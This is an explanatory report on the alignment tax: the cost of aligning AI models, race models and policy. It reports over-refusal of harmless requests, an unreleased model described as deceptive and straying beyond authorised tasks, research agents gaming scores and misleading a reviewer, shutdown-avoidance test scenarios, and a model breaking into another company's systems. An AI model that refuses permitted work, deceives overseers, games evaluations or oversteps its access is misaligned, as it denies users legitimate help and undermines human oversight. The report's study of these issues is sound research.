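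A prize for inventing a method does not cover the cost of using it. If the ten countries were ten developers and a prize cut the cost of the precaution from 6 to 3, the sponsor would still have to pay each developer 2, or 20 in all, on condition that it used the method. A general subsidy to careful companies is riskier, because they can spend it on more powerful models. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* models competing developers that use computing power to improve both safety and performance. It finds that subsidizing safety-conscious developers does not reliably increase safety when they are only slightly more careful than their rivals.

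## The alignment tax and its present size

A sponsor that offers to pay for the use of a safety method needs to know how much it costs to use. The alignment tax is harder to calculate than the price per kilogram of a new refrigerant, because it combines money, time and lost performance, and because nobody sells a fully aligned system to compare in price with an ordinary one.

### Paying the tax or reducing it

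If aligning an AI system cost nothing extra, the alignment tax would be zero and no developer would have a reason to release an unaligned version. If aligning a system made it useless, people would have to choose between a dangerous system and none. Most researchers expect the tax to fall somewhere in between. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished between making companies and governments willing to pay the tax and reducing it. Researchers can reduce it by finding ways to align the systems companies already build, or by speeding up work on other designs that are easier to align. In the case of the ozone treaty, trade restrictions made countries willing to pay for replacing ozone-depleting chemicals, and cheaper substitutes lowered the cost.

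In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led the safety team at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three parts. The performance tax is the ability a system loses when its developer aligns it. The development tax is the cost of researchers, computing power and the people who rate a model's answers. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between finishing a model's initial training and having a version aligned enough to release.

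Leike guessed that InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20 per cent as much to develop as GPT-3. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, but OpenAI could soon do similar work in three months by reusing data and code. The same kind of training later became a commercial success.

If extra computing power can make up for a loss of performance, the loss can be measured in money. If an aligned model must try every task twice and keep the better answer to match the unaligned one, it costs twice as much to run, so the tax is 100 per cent. If it needs four tries on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30 per cent. A company pays this each time someone uses the model, but pays for development only once. How much a delay harms the company depends on how close its rivals are. The tax can also be negative, since some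 developers have found that alignment training raised a model's scores on ordinary tests.

### A definition from geometry

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) defines the performance tax mathematically. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some concepts correspond roughly to directions in this space. Young assumes that safety has a direction and that each capability, such as arithmetic, has its own. Safety training moves the point by a limited distance, *B*. The safety gain is how far the point moves in the safety direction, and the change in a capability is how far it moves in that capability's direction.

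If the two directions are at right angles, training can improve safety without affecting the capability. At any other angle, a move straight towards safety also changes the capability. For a single capability, Young's tax rate, τ, is the square of the cosine of the angle between them. For several, it is the share of the safety direction, from 0 to 1, that lies within the space the capabilities cover. The largest safety gain that leaves every capability unchanged is

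safety gain = *B* × √(1 − τ)

At a tax rate of 0.04, a developer can get 98 per cent of the possible safety gain without losing any capability. At 0.5 it can get 71 per cent, and at 0.9 it can get 32 per cent.

Because of the squaring, the rate is 1 both when the two directions coincide and when they are exactly opposite. Young describes a rate of 1 as meaning that any gain in safety requires a loss of capability, but by the paper's own equations that is true only of opposite directions. If the directions coincide, safety and capability rise together. The rate measures how closely safety and capability are linked, so a developer would still have to find out whether improving one raises or lowers the other.

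The tax has two parts. One arises because a model has to fit many concepts into a limited number of dimensions, so unrelated concepts overlap slightly. With 100 unrelated capabilities and 4,000 dimensions, this adds about 0.025 to the rate, and doubling the dimensions halves it. But if the number of capabilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions, this part does not shrink. The other part arises because the same skill can have both harmless and harmful uses. A model that can persuade can probably manipulate, and knowledge of chemistry covers dangerous compounds as well as harmless ones. Making the model larger would not remove this part.

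Young proposes measuring the rate for each task across models of different sizes, to see where it falls and where it levels off. The theory also implies that a developer could predict which skills will get worse before starting safety training. No experiment has tested these predictions so far. The theory does fit earlier findings, such as that reasoning declines more than other skills, but Young concedes that other theories would fit them too. It also covers only typical inputs, and defending against deliberate attacks probably reduces capability more. Finally, it takes the safety direction as given, so if a developer picks a direction that represents refusing harmful requests, the rate measures only the capability lost to refusals.

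### The cost in reasoning

Safety training can badly damage the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, started with a 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 57.8 per cent accuracy across four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge, and gave safe responses to only 38.3 per cent of harmful requests. They then trained it further on a standard set of short refusals. Safe responses rose to 99.5 per cent, but average accuracy fell to 18.5 per cent, and accuracy on one mathematics test fell from 81.4 to 10.2 per cent.

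Xie's team suspected that the loss in accuracy came from the training examples, which other models had written in a style unlike the model's own. So they had the model reword the examples before training on them. Accuracy then fell by 9 points instead of 39, to 48.7 per cent, and 96.3 per cent of responses were still safe. The rewording takes almost no extra resources.

Other methods change the training, which adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a small sample of ordinary tasks to estimate which changes would disturb general skills, and remove those changes from each safety step. Their method improved the balance between safety and ability on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) train on safety and reasoning tasks together and correct a safety step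 only when it works against reasoning. The table compares their results with those of Xie's team. The two groups used different tests, so only the changes within a row are meaningful.

| Safety training | Parameters | Safety score, before and after | Ability score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusals | 7 billion | 38.3 → 99.5 | 57.8 → 18.5 |
| The same refusals, reworded by the model | 7 billion | 38.3 → 96.3 | 57.8 → 48.7 |
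| SAVeR² | 7 billion | 44.0 → 92.8 | 65.5 → 64.8 |
| SAVeR² | 14 billion | 65.8 → 94.3 | 73.4 → 73.8 |

SAVeR² also worked on DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, whose score on a general knowledge test fell only from 86.6 to 85.3.

However, part of the tax had shifted to refusals of harmless requests. The training raised the share of requests that the 7-billion-parameter model refused, among those that sound harmful but are not, from 4.7 to 47.7 per cent. Extra training on harmless requests brought this down to 22.3 per cent but lowered safety a little. Judging by its safety scores, the model in the table is the version without the extra training, so the model with the near-perfect reasoning score also refuses almost half of such requests.

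### Refusals, languages and filters

Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, is probably the part of the tax that users notice most. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9 per cent of questions on sensitive subjects, such as gender equality and religious tolerance, and 12.4 per cent of harmless ones, such as the importance of family. They measure the tax as the difference between these rates, 11.5 points. The measure is based on only 29 sensitive questions, but it varied so much between models that the developer's choices clearly matter. One Arabic-language model had a gap of 37.6 points, while GPT-5 had almost none and gave the most accurate answers to the sensitive questions.

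The alignment tax also depends on the user's language. For *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) copied four large open models and removed each copy's tendency to refuse. They gave both versions the same harmless but suspicious-sounding requests in six languages, and had another model judge which answer was more helpful. In most of the other languages, the judge preferred the copy more often than it did in English. Safety training also usually protected less well against harmful requests in those languages. Refusals explained only part of the gap. Often both versions answered, but the safety-trained one gave fewer usable details, which a test that only counts refusals would miss.

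Companies also run classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. These don't change the main model's abilities, but they use computing power. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that its first version raised the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent and refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests. A year later it described a version that added about 1 per cent to the cost. The newer system checks every exchange with a test of the model's internal activity that takes little computing power, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. If a full check adds 24 per cent to the cost of an exchange, but only one exchange in 25 needs it, the average increase is about 1 per cent. This cost fell faster than the price of solar panels ever has, but the filters only help stop people from misusing a model and don't make the model itself more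 trustworthy.

### What developers have paid

Companies' decisions add to the evidence from laboratory tests by showing how much performance they are willing to give up for safety. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro and had promised to publish the model's weights (its trained parameters). Anyone can run such a model on their own computers, where the company's filters do not apply, so Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's frank account of this unusual for a model launch.

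The model was still competitive at ordinary programming without the hacking material in its training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7 per cent on a test of programming agents, compared with 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra. Measuring the full tax would require comparing that score with the score of the version trained on the hacking material. Finding a flaw in a program to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it, so the model may have lost some ordinary programming ability too.

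For another Chinese company, Z.ai, the alignment tax was a delay in publishing the weights of its model GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had rewarded the model for finding security flaws, hoping to make it better at programming, and held back the weights because it had become so good at finding those flaws.

OpenAI's case is more about the model's own behaviour than about misuse. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited weeks for a successor. OpenAI also lost the money it spent on any GPT-6.1 work it could not reuse, and it says stricter requirements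 are slowing its releases.

None of the three decisions followed from a treaty. They show that some developers will accept a tax of this size for their own reasons, including reputation and fear of lawsuits or regulation. They are weaker evidence of the typical tax, because a company that finds a precaution too expensive has no reason to announce skipping it.

### When a low price buys less safety

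HFCs were cheap partly because they solved only one of two problems, and some safety methods are easy to adopt partly because they too remove only some of the danger. Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor scored 33 per cent on the hacking test. Without the cut in its training, K3.1 Pro would have scored 57.5 points more than that. The cut removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Moonshot's model is safer than it would have been without the cut, but it's still a far better hacker than its predecessor. And since the weights are public, others can try to train the missing skill back in.

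A low tax can also mean the protection is not working. In Yoon's experiments, one model lost little helpfulness in several languages because its safety training hardly took effect in them. In the comparison published with SAVeR², one rival method wrongly refused only 2 per cent of harmless requests, but it responded safely to only 59 per cent of harmful ones, compared with 52 per cent for a model without safety training.

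Training can also change a model's output more than its decision-making. Zahraei's team looked at the probabilities that models assigned to each possible answer when they refused to answer. These matched survey respondents' opinions slightly better than the answers the models gave freely to other sensitive questions. The training had blocked the expression of this knowledge without removing it. Xie and colleagues found that ten training examples were enough to make a model refuse harmful requests, probably because the training activated something it had already learned. This helps to explain why refusals are so easy to teach. They are also easy to remove, which is how Yoon's team made its comparison models.

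In the SAVeR² tests, DeepSeek-R1 gave a safe answer 95 per cent of the time on one benchmark, but its written reasoning passed the safety check only 38 per cent of the time. For Claude 4 Sonnet the figures were 99 and 49 per cent. So a model can refuse without its reasoning identifying why it should, and it may not refuse when the same danger appears in an unfamiliar form. SAVeR² raised the figure for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to 73 per cent. This improvement is a better reason to value the method than its effect on refusals.

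The larger omission is that most of these studies measure the alignment tax only for refusals and good manners in conversation. Alignment also means that an agent working for hours with access to a company's computers pursues the goal it was given and does not hide its mistakes. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and added invented documents, about 1 per cent of the text, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. They gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or making a successor loyal to the model itself. The added documents reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent, and from 40 to 6 per cent on scenarios for which the team had written no documents. The models lost at most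 4 points on average across seven tests of ability. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training achieved most of the gain in alignment.

That is a small alignment tax for a large change, and most of the change survived later training. But asking a model to choose the better of two described actions tests what it predicts an AI assistant would do. A small model can learn that from documents, and a capable agent may still have its own reasons to act differently when the choice is real.

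A developer that trains against a safety test may improve the score without improving what the test is meant to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, found this problem in tests of both ability and safety. An estimate of the alignment tax therefore applies only to the property the test measures.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

Much of the development tax pays for researchers, who propose a method, run an experiment, check for side effects and start again. AI agents can now do this for some problems. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* describes an early attempt in which nine agents looked for ways to train a model without correct answers. After 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, their best method achieved 97 per cent of the improvement gained by training with correct answers.

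Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known failures in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, flattery of the user, and cheating on the goal of a task. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score combining three to five tests. The agents shared their results to build on one another's work. They never saw the test questions, and the team kept back one further test for each failure to see whether the improvements were real.

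Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents' best methods improved the model on the hidden test for all ten failures, and that these methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The team also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. On all seven failures the humans tackled, the agents found a better method, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20 per cent for the humans. The comparison was uneven because the humans had one attempt and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But being able to make that many attempts is what makes the agents useful. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not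 counting the chips used for training. A human researcher cost $150 an hour, or $1,200 for a method that took the full eight hours.

In an experiment closer to real practice, a different model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. It used only about 2,400 training examples, while published methods for open models use 300,000 or more.

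These results are good evidence that the development tax is falling for failures that people already know how to measure, but weaker evidence about the performance tax. Chen's team rejected a method only if the model did worse by more than the margin of error on one of three tests, which covered school mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. A method could therefore pass despite a small loss on those tests or a large loss in programming. The team also did not check whether the improvements would survive long further training on other tasks, which is how developers build capable agents.

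Agents also can't improve scores on failures that are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test, and those may be the most dangerous failures in a more capable system. According to the essay *can we safely automate alignment research*, one main obstacle is the difficulty of judging the research, and another is the possibility that the AI researchers are scheming against the people they work for. Chen's team saw a mild version of this dishonesty. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in 8 cases by trying to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. The team caught these because the agents were not trying hard to hide them.

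Leike pointed out that an AI system doing alignment research inside a company does not compete with other products, so its developer can accept a large performance tax to make it trustworthy. Delay still matters, because rivals keep improving their models while the research goes on.

### Will the tax grow as models improve?

Most present measurements support those who expect the tax to stay small. Among the 17 models of known size in Zahraei's study, larger ones did not have a higher tax, but the developer's training method did raise it. In one family of models, refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9 to 36 per cent over successive stages of training, while the accuracy of the models' answers held steady. DeepSeek-R1, nearly 50 times the size of the next largest model the SAVeR² team trained, lost little from SAVeR². Leike noted that aligning a model ten times larger takes a similar amount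 of work, so the development tax shrinks as a share of the total. If Young is right, part of the performance tax shrinks too.

The argument for the opposite view is that the task will change. Today's methods depend on people, or tests written by people, to tell good answers from bad ones. Leike expects that to fail once models do work that humans struggle to judge, and developers would then need new methods, however well they had refined the old ones. Chen and colleagues add that experiments may become slower. Their agents could try a method in 30 minutes because the failures showed up in short conversations. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment would also take days. Work on capabilities gets quicker feedback, so alignment could fall steadily behind.

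OpenAI's experience partly fits this worry. The company had aligned GPT-6 Astra well enough to release it, then found that the next version was not good enough. But it released GPT-6.2 within weeks, so if the tax had risen, OpenAI could still bear it.

The two views are mostly about different things. There is fairly good evidence that the alignment tax for preventing known failures in short tasks is flat or falling. Nobody has measured the tax for making a system trustworthy in work that people cannot check, so the claim that it will rise is plausible but rests on argument alone. If alignment fell behind, developers would have to slow down until it caught up, and Leike expects that to be a very difficult coordination problem.

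## How small the alignment tax must be in a race

A developer that accepts the alignment tax gives its rivals an advantage, so its willingness to accept the tax depends on how much that advantage matters and how dangerous it thinks an unaligned system would be. A simplified case with two developers is enough to roughly estimate how large a tax a developer would accept.

### Two developers and one prize

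Suppose two equally good developers are competing to build a very powerful AI system. The winner gets a prize worth 1 and the loser gets *w*, which may be 0. If both take full precautions, each has an even chance of winning and nothing goes wrong. A developer that skips safety raises its chance of winning by *g*, but if it wins, a disaster occurs with probability *d* and leaves both developers with 0.

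If its rival is careful, a developer that is also careful can expect (1 + *w*)/2. A careless one can expect (½ + *g*)(1 − *d*) from winning and (½ − *g*)*w* from losing. Carelessness doesn't pay as long as

*g* ≤ *d* / (2(1 − *d* − *w*))

The right-hand side is the largest alignment tax that both developers will accept, measured as a loss in the probability of winning. In a winner-take-all race, the first to arrive gets nearly the whole prize, so *w* is 0. If *d* is 10 per cent, the limit is then about 5.6 percentage points. A careless developer with that advantage wins 55.6 per cent of the time and avoids disaster in nine out of ten of those wins, so its chance of winning without disaster is 50 per cent, the same as in an even race.

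The last column of the table converts the limit into a delay, assuming that a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. That number comes from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). Gan fitted it to a scenario, so the delays are only illustrations.

| Chance of disaster if a careless developer wins | What the loser gets | Largest advantage both will forgo | Equivalent delay |
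|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.5 points | 8 days |
| 10% | 0 | 5.6 points | 3 months |
| 10% | half the prize | 12.5 points | 7 months |
| 30% | 0 | 21.4 points | 1 year |

The tolerable tax therefore depends on how much danger the developers see and how they expect to share the prize. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it accepted a delay of some weeks, which falls between the first two rows of the table. Nobody can make even this rough comparison for most safety methods, because researchers measure the tax in test scores and don't know how many customers a developer would lose by scoring a few points lower.

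Above the limit, the two developers are in a prisoners' dilemma. If the advantage is 10 points and the danger 10 per cent, a careless developer facing a careful one can expect 0.54, compared with 0.5 if it were careful too. Both therefore skip safety, and each ends up with 0.45. Just below the limit, when the advantage is between 5 and 5.6 points, each developer will be careful if it trusts the other to be, so a promise is enough. Below 5 points, a developer will be careful even if its rival is careless. If the loser gets half the prize, the range in which a promise is enough runs from 9.1 to 12.5 points.

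Disagreement about the danger also matters. Suppose one developer thinks *d* is 10 per cent, the other thinks it is 1 per cent, and skipping safety adds 3 points to a developer's chance of winning. The worried developer takes precautions whatever its rival does, and the confident one does not. If the worried one is right, the chance of disaster is about 5 per cent. The risk comes from the developer that sees the least danger, and the other can do little to reduce it by taking precautions itself.

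The example may be too pessimistic because it treats a disaster as no worse than losing. If a disaster were as bad for both developers as the prize is good, the limit in the second row would rise from 5.6 to 12.5 points. But most of the people a disaster would harm work for neither company, and the calculation leaves out the harm to them.

### Knowing who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team starts with a random capability between 0 and some maximum. Each team picks a safety level from 0 to 1 and subtracts it from its capability, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes a level of "enmity" between teams. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0.5 the losers get half of what the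 winner gets.

The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when the maximum capability is 2, which means talent can make twice as much difference as skipping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
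| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Fewer teams and less enmity make the race safer, but, surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know their positions. A team that knows nothing about its position must choose one safety level for all cases. With two teams and an enmity of 1, cutting safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning by 5 points, but also adds a 10-point risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and loss cancel, so the team has no reason to cut safety.

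Once everyone's capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams matters. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and takes full precautions. The second team can then overtake it by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which gives it nearly a 0.8 chance of the prize instead of none. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety until overtaking isn't worth the risk. At an enmity of 1, it has to cut its safety to 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. The risk is therefore highest when teams know they are nearly level.

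This result does not hold in every model. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, revealing capabilities usually lowers the risk in a 2022 model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, except in a highly rivalrous race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Armstrong's race is close to that exception, because the highest score always wins. Even in Armstrong's model, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if enmity is low and talent matters little.

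Sharing the prize works more reliably. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add to Armstrong's model a pledge that the winner will give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose enmity is 1, the winner gives away half, and each developer considers money given to the causes 80 per cent as good as money it wins. A leader that is ahead by 0.2 can then choose a safety level of 0.36 instead of 0.2. In their model, such a pledge can often make every company better off, most of all when the race is dangerous. It would take effect only if all competitors signed, so no company would give away profits while its rivals kept theirs. But the winner might by then be powerful enough to ignore the contract, a problem Bova and his co-authors acknowledge.

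### When carelessness buys speed

Teams differ in talent in Armstrong's model, but *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes equal talent and looks at speed. A race takes a certain number of steps, and a sole winner gets the whole prize. Taking precautions lowers a developer's payoff at each step. Careless developers move faster, but they may suffer a disaster that destroys their gains. Developers copy others who are doing well rather than calculating the best strategy, and the paper works out which behaviour spreads.

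Suppose careless developers are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. Two careless developers then earn 1.5 times as much per unit of time as two careful ones, but they may lose it all in a disaster. Carelessness is better for the group only if the chance of disaster is below 33 per cent. A single developer has a stronger incentive to be careless. Suppose its rival is careful half the time and careless the other half. A careless developer takes the whole prize against a careful rival and shares it with a careless one, while a careful developer gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. On average, the careless developer therefore earns three times as much before counting its extra speed, and 4.5 times as much with it. Carelessness spreads unless the chance of disaster is above 78 per cent.

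When the chance of disaster is between 33 and 78 per cent, developers would do better if all were careful, but they end up careless. Han's team argues that regulation helps only in that range, because above it fear keeps developers careful anyway, and below it a rule would slow down work that is worth the risk. But the team measures social welfare by the developers' average payoff, and a 20 per cent chance of disaster might be worth it to the developers even if it is unacceptable to everyone else.

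The model's result for the alignment tax is also discouraging. If better methods cut the speed advantage of careless developers from 1.5 to 1.1, the range in which developers end up careless against their common interest becomes 9 to 70 per cent. This is wider than before, with almost the same upper end. Most of the temptation comes from winning the whole prize, and any lead is enough for that. When the race is short, spending on precautions doesn't affect these boundaries, so a cheaper safety method helps little unless it is also as fast as taking no precautions.

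The two-developer example is more hopeful because in it the advantage shrinks as the tax does. The models differ in how likely a small lead is to win. For a single product, a lead of a few weeks is probably worth little, since customers can switch when a better one appears. It could be worth far more if AI systems were speeding up their own development, because a small lead would then grow.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), also from Han's group, simulates developers that compete only with their neighbours in a network. When a few developers have many connections and most have few, careless behaviour is much rarer than when all have the same number. This suggests that regulators could concentrate on the best-connected companies. But the simulations involve at least a hundred developers, while only a handful build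 the most capable models.

### A calibrated race between three developers

Gan's November 2026 paper models a race between three developers, who divide their computing power among serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI, and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan takes the main numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group. At full speed, the race lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent.

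In this model, each month of delay adds to what researchers know about safety before the more dangerous systems arrive. A developer in the race accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the risk by at least 8.3 per cent. If one rule covers all three developers, a cut of 0.25 per cent a month is enough, because delay then only postpones their profits. (Gan measures risk as cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small.)

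The difference has two causes. A developer counts only its own one-third share of the danger its speed creates, which raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 per cent. The other 7.5 percentage points come from the prize, because a month's delay improves rivals' odds of winning it. A common rule that left only 0.06 per cent of computing power for research on stronger models would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6 per cent. If the rule could delay the end of the race by no more than a year, the risk would still be 47 per cent.

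A developer that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. When one of the three slows to the rule's pace, the other two reduce the share of their computing power that goes to research from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent, and this is 27 per cent of the reduction that the rule would achieve.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates from data. Because Gan set the value of a lead to make racing developers choose the 18-month pace, the paper can't show that real developers would race that fast. If a lead mattered half as much, the race would take 29 months and the risk would be 49 per cent. If the danger at full speed were 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule would still cut it to 4 per cent, but more of the difference would come from developers ignoring the danger they impose on one another than from the prize. The model also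 leaves out the income developers earn from customers along the way, which might make them more patient.

More competitors generally make the race faster. Gan's race lasts 28 months with two developers and 15 with four. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes another 2026 model, in which each new company leads all the others to spend a larger share on speed and a smaller share on safety. In most industries more competition is good for customers, so an authority that promotes competition and one that worries about catastrophe may want opposite things.

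Cheaper computing can have the same effect. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* represents the alignment tax as a number for how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Suppose performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, and the odds of avoiding disaster start at 9 to 1. If a developer quadruples the computing power for both and the number is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 10 to about 7 per cent. If the number is 1.5, the chance rises to about 14 per cent, because the extra computing power for safety doesn't make up for the added difficulty of making a stronger system safe.

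A tax on chips would do harm in the first case. In the second case, cheaper chips make the race more dangerous and a tax on chips would make it safer. Regulators would therefore need to know how the alignment tax changes as systems improve, which nobody has measured for difficult work.

### People who fall behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people respond to a race, which models assume. Participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe move advanced a player one step. An unsafe move advanced them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff, but it also added to their chance of a setback if they won or tied. For a player who made only unsafe moves, that chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The game lasted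 at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round.

The data supported neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions. Players made unsafe moves about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60. Their general attitude to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices. Participants in every group often chose unsafe development.

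Across 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the clearest other pattern was imitation. If the opponent had just made an unsafe move, the odds that a player would make one nearly doubled, other things being equal. Players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead.

The evidence for falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker than the evidence for imitation. The effect of position was statistically significant only in the analysis that accounted for each player's first move, and only narrowly. It applied when both players had just been careful, but among players who had just made an unsafe move, a lead did not make another unsafe move less likely. The researchers chose these tests after seeing that their predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm the results.

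The setback also fell only on the player who took the risk, so the experiment tested how people gamble with their own winnings. It left out the danger that one developer's carelessness poses to the others, which is what makes an AI race a coordination failure. Companies, unlike the players, also have boards, lawyers and months to think. Still, one would expect imitation if developers cut corners mainly because they see others doing it. A visible breach by one company would then do more damage than the risk it creates directly.

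### Risk compensation

Lowering the alignment tax may also fail because of risk compensation, in which people take more risks because a precaution has made each one smaller. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely cancelled out the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* uses a model that the political scientist Robert Trager developed with several colleagues to explain why a breakthrough that made many AI systems cheap to align might leave them as risky as before. A safer method lets a company build an equally capable system with less risk or a more capable system with the same risk, and a company with close rivals will want the more capable system.

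In the two-developer example, lowering the alignment tax is safe, but partly fixing unaligned systems can raise the chance of disaster. Suppose that the tax is 4 points and that skipping precautions carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Both developers take precautions, because the tax is below the limit of 5.6 points. If a free technique then halves the danger of skipping precautions, the limit falls to 2.6 points. Neither developer takes full precautions any longer, and the chance of disaster rises from 0 to 5 per cent. If researchers had instead cut the tax from 4 points to 2, both developers would have continued to take precautions.

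In richer models, developers can also respond to a lower alignment tax by going faster. *Notes on risk compensation* shows that this can happen even without competition, in a model with only one developer. The developer chooses how capable a system to build. More capability brings more benefit and more risk, and safety research reduces the risk from each unit of capability. In the simplest version, a developer that considers life without AI as bad as a catastrophe always chooses the level of capability that gives a 37 per cent chance of survival, no matter how much safety research others do.

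The result is worse if the developer values life without AI, because it then has something to lose and starts out cautious. With little safety research, it builds nothing and everyone survives. If it values life without AI at 1 unit and safety research rises from 2 units to 4, it raises capability from 1 to 3, and the chance of survival falls from 61 to 47 per cent. The developer is better off by its own standards, since a system that works would now be worth more, but people who share the risk and not the benefit are worse off. These percentages depend on a particular risk formula, although the essay argues that the tendency holds for many others.

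Risk compensation can be strong only if developers are building less capable systems than they could. A company that already builds the most capable system it can cannot respond to a safety improvement by going faster, so the improvement lowers the risk. According to Modeling Cooperation, small improvements may therefore help most when companies care little about safety. If companies are already somewhat careful, only a large fall in the alignment tax is sure to help, because it takes them to the limit of what they can build, and further improvements can then only increase safety.

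A reader of *Notes on risk compensation* replied that developers were not holding back much, and that safety work also helps them agree on how large the risks are. The author agreed that they showed little restraint at the time, but expected more once systems offered both great benefits and great dangers. Developers may be getting closer to that point, since OpenAI and Moonshot have both given up some performance or time for safety this year. A company that does so could give up less once safety measures take less time or reduce performance less.

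Faster racing may cancel only part of the safety gain, as it does in Gan's model. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive, the chance of catastrophe at an unchanged pace would fall from 75 to 63 per cent, but racing developers would speed up and raise it to 66 per cent. Across a range of larger improvements, the speed-up would cancel 26 to 34 per cent of the reduction in risk. Safety research is therefore worthwhile in the model, though far less effective than a common pace. The fraction cancelled is specific to Gan's assumptions, and results in other models range from no loss to complete cancellation.

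### Safety policies that mention rivals

Some companies' safety policies say how they will respond to careless rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced that the company might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the situation had changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and judge that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the whole framework after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

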